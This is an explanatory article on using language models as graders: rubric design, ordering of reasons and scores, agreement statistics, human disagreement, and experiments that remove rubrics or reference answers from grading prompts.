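# Rubrics and written reasoning in grading by language models: accuracy and human spot-checks

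## What a grading model does and how its agreement with people is measured

A grading model is a language model that reads a piece of free-form text and assigns it a score, or a pass or fail. It is also called an LLM judge, autorater or autograder. The text may be a student's essay, a proof, an answer to a medical question or the output of another language model. People who set up such graders are often advised to give the model a rubric, which is a written standard that lists what a good answer must contain, and to have the model explain each score. Either practice could bring the model's scores closer to those of human graders. It could also help a person who reads a sample of the grades find the wrong ones, though a practice might have one of these effects without the other. To judge either practice, one needs to know how the grading works and what "closer" means.

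### One answer, from prompt to score

The model works from a prompt, which is text that contains everything it needs for the task. Here is a short one for a school science question.

> Grade the student's answer using the rubric.
>
> **Question.** Why does ice float on water?
>
> **Reference answer.** Water expands when it freezes, because hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, and a solid floats on any liquid denser than itself.
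>
> **Student's answer.** Ice floats because it is lighter. When water freezes it expands, so the same amount takes up more room.
>
> **A. Density.** 2 points: ice is less dense than liquid water. 1 point: ice is "lighter". 0 points: neither.
>
> **B. Cause.** 2 points: hydrogen bonds hold the molecules farther apart in ice. 1 point: water expands when it freezes. 0 points: neither.
>
> **C. Floating.** 2 points: a solid floats on a liquid denser than itself. 1 point: mentions buoyancy but not density. 0 points: neither.
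>
> For each criterion, give your reasons in one sentence and then a score. End with the total out of 6.

The rubric has three criteria, each of which a grader can judge separately. Each point value has a score description, which states what an answer needs to earn those points. The reference answer is optional. A model might reply that the student calls ice lighter without mentioning density (1 point), reports the expansion without explaining it (1 point) and gives no general rule about floating (0 points), for a total of 2. If a reader sees these remarks, they are the justification of the score.

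Because the prompt demands a score on each criterion, its rubric is analytic. Ask instead for one overall score from 0 to 6 that weighs density, cause and floating together, and the rubric becomes holistic. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, take this distinction from the education literature, where a rubric has to describe levels of performance as well as name criteria. An analytic scheme does its arithmetic in the open. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software that sends the model each criterion in a separate request and then combines the verdicts. When all the weights are positive, the result is a weighted average:

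score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here vᵢ runs from 0 (criterion not met) to 1 (fully met), and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. The ice answer gets ½, ½ and 0, so its score is 0.33 with equal weights and 0.375 if density counts double. Under a holistic rubric, the model weighs the criteria itself, and nobody can see the weights.

The order of the reply also matters, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The ice prompt asks for reasons first, so the reasons can influence the score. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) used a prompt that told GPT-4 to print only two scores on one line and explain them on the next, so the explanation could not influence the scores.

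Programmers can decide whether the score or the reason comes first without noticing. When software asks for a reply in named fields, the model fills them in the order the programmer listed them. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes this behaviour for Gemini models, and a forum thread, *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, quotes OpenAI's documentation to the same effect. If "score" is listed above "reason", the written reason comes too late to affect the score. However, some models reason privately before they write anything visible, so a score at the top of the reply may still follow long deliberation.

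### From the 2023 papers to developers' guides

Older software scored generated text by counting the word sequences it shared with a reference text. The best-known of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, correlate poorly with human judgment, especially on creative tasks. Early in 2023, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* treated ChatGPT as a human rater, gave it instructions specific to the task and the quality being scored, and found high correlations with human judgments in most cases. In *G-Eval*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave the model the task and the criteria, then had it write its own evaluation steps before scoring each aspect. With GPT-4 as the grader, the ranking of summaries correlated with the human ranking at 0.514, where 1 would mean the same order. This was much higher than any earlier method had achieved, but GPT-4's ranking still differed a lot from the human one.

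Also in 2023, Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee published an early test that Huynh and colleagues cite as evidence that models can produce evaluations consistent with those of experts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected votes from experts and the public on which of two chatbots had answered better, and had GPT-4 vote as well. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, a figure that surveys such as *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) still repeat. Zheng and colleagues claimed two advantages for the method, scalability and explainability. The agreement figure was based on about 6,000 human votes, while for explainability they pointed to a sample explanation.

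Developers have since added the practice to their documentation. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* recommends detailed rubrics and a restricted output such as "correct" or "incorrect". It also tells users to have the model think before scoring and then to discard the reasoning. The stated purpose is better grading, and a person who follows the advice exactly never reads the reasoning. The guide's samples do not always follow its advice. In one, the model must give a rating from 1 to 5 and nothing else, and only the two ends of the scale are described. Researchers also leave the middle of a scale undefined. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) used G-Eval to rate how human a chatbot sounded, with criteria that described only a 1 and a 5.

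OpenAI's *Graders* describes a grader that receives a reference answer and a model's answer, then returns a number and a list of reasoning steps. The documentation says the steps give the grader room to reason, but the output format it shows lists the number first. The same page tells users to check that the grader ranks answers as their own experts do. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, but the advice to test a grader against people is not unique to OpenAI. Promptfoo, a testing tool, tells users to calibrate the grader on examples labelled pass or fail before they trust it.

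### Putting a number on agreement

In a hypothetical example, a human and a model each mark the same 100 answers pass or fail. Each grader passes 90 answers, including 84 that both pass.

| | Model passes | Model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Human fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match. Here it is 84 + 4, or 88%, which is lower than the 90% that a grader would reach by passing every answer without reading it.

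Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the graders actually cover:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is what the pass-everything grader gets. But kappa depends on the pass rate. If each grader had passed 50 of the 100 answers and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. Kappa also treats the six good answers that the model failed and the six bad ones that it passed as the same kind of error. Someone concerned about bad answers being passed needs to know what share of them the model caught, which here was only 4 of the 10 that the human failed. That share can't be calculated from the 88% agreement or the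 kappa of 0.33 alone.

Agreement is also harder to measure when graders use a scale, because a grader can differ from the human by a little or a lot. Suppose a human scores five answers to the ice question at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of 6. Grader P gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, one point too many each time. Grader Q matches the human on the first four answers but gives the best one 0.

| Statistic | Grader P | Grader Q |
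|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.83 | 0.00 |

By one row P is useless and by another it is perfect.

Quadratic weighted kappa squares the size of each disagreement and averages the squares. It then divides that average by the one expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 for P and 1 − 5/5 = 0 for Q. It penalizes near misses only lightly, so a grader can score well while seldom giving the exact mark. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a grading model on 100 chatbot conversations with synthetic reference labels. The model reached a weighted kappa of 0.72 on the naturalness of the replies, but it matched the exact label no more than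 58% of the time on any of the four graded scales.

Rank correlation measures only how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. Spearman's version correlates the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Q, they agree on six pairs and disagree on four, so tau is 0.2. Huynh and colleagues chose tau because models often compress or shift the scale relative to people. That is a sensible choice for comparing chatbots but a poor one where a pass mark decides something, because tau can't detect a grader that is uniformly generous. In the chatbot test above, overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the reference but still ran 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

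Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, in points. A RAND report that compares five ways of building automated graders uses a normalised form of it. The statistic is easy to understand, but a grader can do well on it without telling essays apart. If a human gives 80 essays out of 100 a score of 4, ten a 3 and ten a 5, a grader that always gives a 4 has an average error of only 0.2 points. The average also cannot distinguish P from Q.

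The intraclass correlation asks how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = σ²(answers) / (σ²(answers) + σ²(graders) + σ²(error))

The middle term in the denominator captures steady leniency or severity. Some versions of the ICC leave it out and would give P a perfect 1, so a paper that reports "the ICC" has to specify which version it used. The ICC also depends on how much the answers in the batch differ. Setting leniency aside, an error variance of 0.25 gives an ICC of 0.8 when the variance among answers is 1 and 0.5 when it is 0.25, even though the graders are equally careful in both cases.

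A person who checks a sample of grades can find P by regrading any one answer, but can find Q only if the sample includes the fifth answer.

### When the human graders disagree

Using any of these statistics this way assumes that the human score is correct. But human graders disagree, sometimes for good reason. The student who called ice "lighter" also wrote that the same amount of water takes up more room when frozen, which describes density without naming it. One teacher would give 2 points for criterion A and another would give 1, so no grading model can match both.

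Human grading errors limit what agreement rates can show. Suppose two teachers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of pass-or-fail answers, independently of each other. They will agree on 82% of answers. A flawless grader would agree with either teacher on 90%, so a comparison with one teacher would count 10% of its correct verdicts as errors. A model that is wrong on 5% of answers would agree with either teacher on 86%, more than the teachers agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern when they left out ties, with GPT-4 agreeing with humans 85% of the time and humans agreeing with one another 81% of the time. Such a result fits equally well with a model that is merely more consistent than the average voter and has faults of its own, so it does not prove, as people sometimes assume, that the model grades as well as a person.

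A model's agreement with people should therefore be compared with people's agreement with each other. *TencentLLMEval* (2023) reported agreement of 0.41 between GPT-4 and people, against 0.63 among the people, and GPT-4 should be judged by the gap of 0.22. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison more widely in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, testing 11 models on 20 sets of human judgments. Where they had several annotators, they estimated an upper bound on agreement by comparing single annotators with the group's pooled verdict.

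On the QAGS dataset, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 against a human bound of 0.74, which leaves almost no room for improvement. On the categorical part of Topical Chat, a set of dialogue ratings, it reached only 0.05 against a bound of 0.58, so it rarely matched the human ratings even though people largely agreed with each other. For one set of safety ratings, the bound was only 0.27, so even a very good grader would have scored low. GPT-4o scored −0.24 on that set, which is worse than chance and can't be explained by human disagreement. A model can also exceed the bound, for the reason the example of the two teachers illustrates. On generated recipes, GPT-4o's rank correlation was 0.78 against a bound of 0.65.

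Measured agreement also depends on which people supply the scores. On graded scales, every model that Bavaresco and colleagues tested agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models pick up easily. An article in ACM Queue points out that models outperform specialists on some tasks. On those tasks, the specialists' verdict is no longer a gold standard, and a disagreement may be the human's mistake.

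Clearer tasks improve agreement somewhat. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that two experts working separately should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a task, and advises refining any task where they don't. Huynh and colleagues found significantly higher agreement between people and models where the people agreed more with each other.

### Agreement between models

Comparing a grading model with another model is faster and cheaper than collecting expert grades, but it doesn't measure agreement with people. *Beyond Single-Turn* mentions JudgeLM, a family of models trained to grade, which can agree with their teacher model more than 90% of the time. A model can score higher on that measure by copying its teacher's mistakes.

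Disagreement between models gives some information about their error rates. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, decide whether research reports met the same list of yes-or-no criteria. Their verdicts matched 78.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.53. If each criterion has a right answer, one model was wrong in each mismatch, so their error rates add up to at least 21.5%. High agreement doesn't show that error rates are low, because both models may give the same wrong answer.

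Figures from *GuessArena* (2025), which compared several models with human labels on 1,200 items, show roughly how often that happens. GPT-4o differed from the human label on 92 items, a majority vote of the other models differed on 113, and GPT-4o and the majority differed from each other on 143. If the two had never erred on the same item, they would have differed on 92 + 113 = 205. The actual number is 62 lower, so both must have missed the human label on at least 31 items. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed it on about nine. *GuessArena* takes its figures to suggest that the choice of grading model matters little, which may be right for average scores. But a second model is less useful for finding individual wrong grades than its own accuracy suggests, because its mistakes fall disproportionately on items that the first model also got wrong.

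## Why criteria and reasons should help, and where the argument falls short

Human graders work to some standard. If the prompt does not contain that standard, the grading model has to use its own, which may differ from theirs. Putting the standard in the prompt as a rubric should therefore bring the model's scores closer to the human ones. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) made an early version of this argument, attributing the shortcomings of earlier model graders to a vaguely defined scoring principle. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a rubric as the specification of a measurement, so changing the rubric changes what the same model measures.

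The argument for putting reasons first is that a model's reasons can influence its score only if it writes them before the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* against a widely used prompt that asked for the scores first. They reversed the order and called the explanation "evaluation evidence".

People often add that written reasons help whoever checks the grades. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) claims in one sentence that explanations help users understand and trust a result and also make it more accurate, but these two claims need separate evidence.

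### Whether the model reads the rubric as people meant it

A rubric can set the standard for a model's grading only if the model acts on what the rubric means. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by keeping every score description but reversing the numbers, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. They then converted the scores back to the original scale. Models do not always give the same score twice, so the researchers also ran the original prompt twice for comparison.

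Seven models graded five sets of answers. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the numbers on the scale changed more scores than simply running the prompt again, and the effect was statistically clear in 25. When GPT-5.4 graded a summary twice with the same prompt, it gave the same score 86% of the time. When the numbers were reversed, it kept its score 82% of the time. On a ten-point scale for chatbot answers, the figures were 74% and 59%. A reversed scale is unusual, and human graders might make mistakes with it too, but the numbers on a scale evidently affect scores independently of the words beside them.

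In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians and had a model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite, leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the reversals, some of which may have been faulty. The result is a good reason to distrust small graders, but it is weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

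A model may also interpret a criterion differently depending on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes verdicts on one criterion that change with the others, even though the answer stays the same. This is an argument for sending each criterion in a separate request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software does.

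Sometimes a rubric has no single correct reading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), human examiners read a rubric for Thai bar-exam essays in two legitimate ways. On the strict reading, an essay that omitted the decisive citation got a low mark even if its final answer was right. The more capable models converged on one reading, and only one model in the panel, a small one, took the reading held by a minority of examiners. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that such convergence can do harm because it makes an open question look settled. For example, if all the models agree on what "harmful" means, a reader may never learn that reasonable people disagree about it.

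### What the rubric leaves out

Human graders also reward things that aren't in the rubric. If teachers give the ice question an extra point for a clear diagram, a model that follows the rubric perfectly will never award it. An incomplete rubric could even reduce agreement with the teachers, because the model would follow it instead of a general impression that it might have shared with them.

The problem is worse when a model writes the rubric. In one example from *RubricBench* (2026), a programming request could not be met in full. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, while the model's rubric checked for specific software libraries. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that human rubrics improved accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones in a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons. It warns that a model-written rubric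 may be worse than no rubric.

### When the criteria conflict

Even a complete rubric that everyone reads the same way may not determine a result. Suppose answer A scores 5 on safety and 2 on concision, while answer B scores 3 on safety and 5 on concision. Which answer is better depends on how much safety counts relative to concision.

| Weight on safety | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
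| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 | A |

A rubric that lists the two criteria without weights doesn't favour either answer. The missing weights also affect grades for single answers. With a pass mark of 4, answer A fails under the first weighting and passes under the last.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied what models do in this situation. They use the term *silent value completion* for when a model names a winner without stating the extra premise, such as a weighting, that the choice needs. The term refers only to the model's output, not to its internal reasoning or intent. To decide whether a rubric supports a verdict, they calculate one answer's lead over the other under every weighting the rubric allows. The rubric supports a winner only if the same answer leads every time.

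In the example, A's lead over B is 5w − 3, where w is the weight on safety. With no guidance, w can be anything from 0 to 1, so the lead ranges from −3 to 2 and the rubric doesn't determine a winner. If the rubric says that safety counts at least as much as concision, the lead can still be as low as −0.5, so either could win. If it says that safety must carry at least 65% of the weight, A leads by at least 0.25 and wins whatever the exact weight is.

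Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to measure the behaviour. Its tasks are simple, such as naming the larger of two numbers, and each answer passes or fails on correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. In the most controlled test, the models saw only which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves. They had to choose an answer if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and reply that the result was undetermined if each answer was ahead on something. The models were instructed not to weight the criteria or take a majority vote.

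Six open-weight models, running without a reasoning step, got every clear-cut pair right but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted. Many of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places. The 577 choices that stayed the same all went to the answer that won more criteria, as if the models had applied the majority rule that the prompt banned.

Reasoning almost eliminated this error. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicting pairs. However, better reasoning cannot supply a rule that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the text of 200 conflicting pairs of answers, each in both orders, with no instructions about trade-offs. It chose a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all cases) it did not state the premise behind the choice. Its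 verdicts on the separate criteria showed the conflict every time. When the prompt included the rule, it chose no winners in these cases, though the required reply format had also changed.

When a rubric gives no weights, a reader who counts the criteria equally is adding an assumption, and here that assumption decides the result in favour of B. Many teachers would assume the same as the model, but one more line in the rubric would make it explicit. The ice rubric avoids the problem because its point values fix how the criteria combine, which is not true of a holistic rubric or a checklist without weights.

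A model's agreement with a human grader cannot show that the rubric supported the verdict. If both prefer A, the reason may be that both give more weight to safety. A human grader who values brevity would then disagree with the model, even though the model and the rubric had not changed. Testing whether the rubric produced the agreement requires removing or changing the rubric and measuring agreement again.

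A verdict can also follow from the rubric and still disagree with the person. Pan and colleagues showed this without a grading model by applying their rule to human judgments from MultiPref, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. When the rule used a person's own judgments on the three criteria, it contradicted that person's overall preference in only 16 of 2,707 comparisons. When it used the average judgments of the other three people, it did so in 780, or 28.8%. These people's overall preferences therefore followed closely from the three criteria, but they disagreed about how well each answer met them, and a rubric that only names its criteria does not resolve that disagreement.

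### Grading as a transfer of criteria

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes grading with a rubric as *criteria transfer*. On this view, a rubric implies a whole scoring procedure, including what counts as evidence and where one score ends and the next begins. The task is to transfer that procedure to a model in a form that is stable and can be checked.

They identify three points where the transfer fails. In *rubric execution drift*, the model reinterprets the same rubric each time, so its scores change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the criteria. *Unverifiable score attribution* means that nobody can check the model's reasons for a score against the text. *Human-scale misalignment* means that the model's scores do not follow the boundaries people use, perhaps because it is consistently stricter.

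The simple argument for rubrics overlooks how good an essay must be to earn each score. A rubric may describe a 4 as "well organized" without conveying how well organized the essay has to be, which human graders usually learn from marked examples. For this reason, Hong and colleagues' system, Rulers, fits its final scores to a set of human-graded answers. This fitting could also hide a gap in the rubric, because it can pick up how human graders weigh qualities even when the rubric doesn't state those weights. Agreement with human graders would improve, but the written criteria would still not explain the grades.

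### Whether the score follows from the reasons

Asking a model to explain its score can change the score, even when the model writes the explanation afterwards. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), ChatGPT rated the coherence of summaries. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when it could print only a number and 0.56 when it gave a number and then explained it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model which has to explain its rating picks one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to people's. Some of the gain may come from the wording of the prompt, since merely removing the number-only restriction raised the correlation to 0.46, although most replies still contained only a number.

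The reasons-first argument also assumes that a score written after reasons depends on them. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had models rate the severity of problems in 25 sets of dialogues on a scale of 1 to 10. One version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, even though the reasons were similar. A later version showed almost no difference. The researchers did not collect human ratings, so the experiment shows that order can affect scores but not which order is more accurate.

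A model can also settle on an answer before it writes any reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions and examined their internal activity just before the reasoning began. On most tasks, a simple classifier could predict the final answer from this activity with high accuracy. It was less accurate on logical deduction, which required more working out. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But substituting reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of the answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. So a model may not need written reasons to reach its answer but still be misled by bad ones. These were not grading tasks, but a model that judges fluency quickly could behave the same way.

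Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied graders that gave a verdict first and then kept writing. The reasoning that followed led to the opposite verdict in 0% to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the model. This probably understates what reasoning can do, since a model that has already written a verdict may tend to give reasons that support it.

Good reasons do not guarantee a good score either. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares models with expert graders on students' mathematics, a model sometimes named the student's key error and still gave too many points. Xu (2026) found a similar gap in fact-checking in *Cherry-pick Override*. Four models were allowed to label the evidence for a claim as conflicting, but they picked a side on 21% to 48% of the claims that had that label in the dataset. When Xu asked again in a fresh conversation, two of the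 models recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong.

### Whether reasons make a grade easier to check

Reading a model's one- or two-sentence explanation of a score takes less time than grading the answer from scratch. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) compares these explanations to the notes that experts attach to sample answers when they train human graders, and suggests that experts review the model's explanations as evidence that the scores are valid. Some errors should be easy to catch this way. For example, if the model writes that a student never mentioned density, a checker can look for the word in the answer.

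Checking the reasons reveals a mistake only if it shows up in them. In 49 of GPT-6.1-sol's silent choices, the reply gave a correct verdict on every criterion and then named a winner. A checker who verified each statement would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was a weighting that the reply did not mention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call presenting a value judgment as if it were the only possible reading *normative smuggling*. The reasons also leave out any strength that the model overlooked, so the checker may have to read the whole answer anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason for every verdict so that reviewers can inspect it, but they warn that models construct these reasons after the fact and that the reasons do not replace human review.

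### What the experiments should find

If a rubric helps by telling the model what standard the human graders use, it should raise the model's agreement with them most when that standard is unusual and least when the model would have guessed it. Replacing the rubric with one for a different standard should lower agreement, while rewording or renumbering the same rubric should have no effect. Adding weights, or a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria, should help mainly on answers that meet some criteria but not others. If the human graders never used the rubric, giving it to the model may not help.

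If reasons help by shaping the score, changing the reasons should change the score, and writing them first should work better than giving a bare score or explaining it afterwards. If explaining the score afterwards helped just as much, that would suggest the gain came from the wording of the prompt. The benefit should be largest on tasks where the grader has to work something out, such as checking a proof. It should be smaller for models that reason before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, which is why *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) treats this native reasoning separately from prompted reasoning.

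Agreement statistics cannot test the claim about checking, so researchers have to give people a set of grades, some wrong, and show the model's reasons to only half the people. If the claim is right, those who see the reasons should find more of the wrong grades in the same time, without rejecting more of the correct ones.

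## Experiments that remove the rubric or the reference answer

The most direct way to test what a rubric contributes is to delete it from the prompt, have the same model regrade the same answers, and see whether its scores move away from those of human graders. Researchers have done this with chatbot answers, proofs, essays and stories, and some have also deleted the reference answer. The results seem to conflict, with grading getting much worse without the rubric in some experiments and barely changing in others.

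### Removing one part at a time

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed the criteria and the reference answer from the grading prompt, separately and then together. They used BiGGen-Bench, a collection of chatbot tasks such as following instructions, reasoning and using tools, with handwritten criteria and human scores. The full prompt contained the task, the answer to grade, a reference answer worth 5 points, the quality to judge and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The model wrote feedback and then a score. In a second version, GPT-4o gave only the score. The researchers sampled five scores per answer, averaged them and correlated the averages with the human scores.

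| In the prompt | GPT-4o, reasons first | GPT-4o, score only | Llama 3.1 70B, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.570 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.346 |

When GPT-4o wrote its reasons before grading, removing the reference answer lowered its performance by 0.028 and removing the criteria lowered it by 0.075. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, much more than the two separate drops combined. Each part can therefore partly replace the other. A model can infer many of the criteria from an answer that earned full marks, and good criteria describe much of what such an answer contains. Llama, the weaker grader, had a larger drop than GPT-4o every time.

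Yamauchi and colleagues also measured how well the five scores for each answer agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.896 with neither part, even though its correlation with human scores had fallen by more than a quarter. Without human scores, someone who looked for wrong grades by running the grader several times and checking where the scores differed would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

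In the second version, written reasoning helped when the prompt left out the criteria. Reasons made no difference with the full prompt (0.666 against 0.664) or when only the reference answer was removed. They added 0.021 when only the criteria were removed and 0.065 when both were. The gains were larger when the researchers took one score per answer, always choosing the model's most likely next word, instead of averaging five. Reasons then added 0.064 without the criteria and 0.088 with neither part, but still nothing with the full prompt. A plausible explanation is that a model without criteria has to work out what a good answer needs, and writing helps it do that.

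Writing reasons also made the scores more repeatable when the criteria were missing, raising alpha from 0.818 to 0.909. The same happened when the reference answer was removed on EvalBiasBench, a second set of tasks that includes deliberately misleading answers. GPT-4o's alpha was 0.647 when it gave only a score and 0.869 when it wrote reasons first. Yamauchi and colleagues do not report how well the scores on that set correlate with human scores.

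The descriptions of the middle scores mattered little. The correlation with human scores was slightly higher when the prompt described only scores 1 and 5 than when it described all five. The sample prompt in Anthropic's guide that describes only the two ends of its scale may therefore lose little by omitting the middle. Averaging five scores instead of using one raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.635 to 0.666 with the full prompt, about as much as the reference answer added.

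Both models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Llama 3.1 is from the same year. Neither model produces hidden reasoning before it replies. All the tasks were in English.

### Keeping the official answer but not the criteria

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort. These six configurations answered 24 open-ended questions, then graded their own and one another's answers. The questions came from three Taiwanese national examinations and covered eight subjects. They required short answers, essays and drawings, and the models described the drawings in words.

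Lin checked the models' grading with two extra answer sheets, called anchors, whose correct marks were known in advance, rather than having a person grade any of the answers. One sheet was blank and should earn nothing, while the other copied the published official answers and should earn nearly full marks. The models gave the blank sheet zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. Lin left eight questions out of the official-answer check because they had no published answer.

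The anchors rule out a grader that scores at random or gives everyone the same mark. But they test only the two ends of the scale, and the difficult decisions are about partial credit. The second anchor was also easy to score, because the prompt contained the same official answer and the model only had to recognize a match.

Lin then had the six configurations regrade twelve of the questions with less guidance. The intraclass correlation among the grading models was 0.880 with the complete rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, after the criteria and score levels were removed. When the official answer was removed too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and average scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. The paper's title can mislead here because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric. If "rubric" means only the criteria and score descriptions, removing it had almost no effect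 on agreement, which dropped sharply only when the official answer was also removed.

The loss varied by question. Lin measured how far apart the graders placed the six sets of answers. Removing the official answer left this spread unchanged on a mathematics question and a civics question that a model could answer by itself. On questions that a grader could check only against the official answer, the spread shrank to 30–36% of its original size.

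Reasoning effort mattered more in the same condition. With the complete rubric, raising a grader's effort changed its average score by at most 0.006 of full marks. With neither part, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores differed from the original consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This agrees with Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that written reasoning in a much older model helped most when the prompt did not contain the scoring standard.

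The essays are a weak point of Lin's experiment. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no published official answer, so there was no answer to keep when Lin removed the criteria. The model graders scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another whatever the prompt contained. Either the essays were equally good or the models could not tell them apart, and only human graders could determine which.

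The same is true of the whole experiment, because an intraclass correlation among models measures only how consistent they are with one another. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three models and three human examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. Alpha was 0.77 among the models and 0.36 among the examiners. The models agreed on one reading of the grading rules, on which the examiners were split, so the models' higher alpha is not evidence that they graded better.

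### Mathematical proofs with human grades

Proofs offer a better test because experts have graded them on a scale with partial credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7 with the help of a marking scheme, a rubric for one problem that assigns points to particular steps. Six models then graded proofs with the marking scheme, a reference solution, both or neither. The table gives the average distance from the expert's score for four of the models.

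| In the prompt | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme and reference solution | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 2.20 |
| Marking scheme only | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 1.83 |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | 1.40 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Neither | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.84 | 3.00 |

Here the marking scheme improved grading more than the reference solution did, the reverse of Lin's result. For five of the six models, the marking scheme alone gave a smaller error than the scheme and the solution together. Only o3 did best with both, grading within one point of the expert on 76.5% of proofs, up from 49.5% with neither. When more than one expert graded a proof, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

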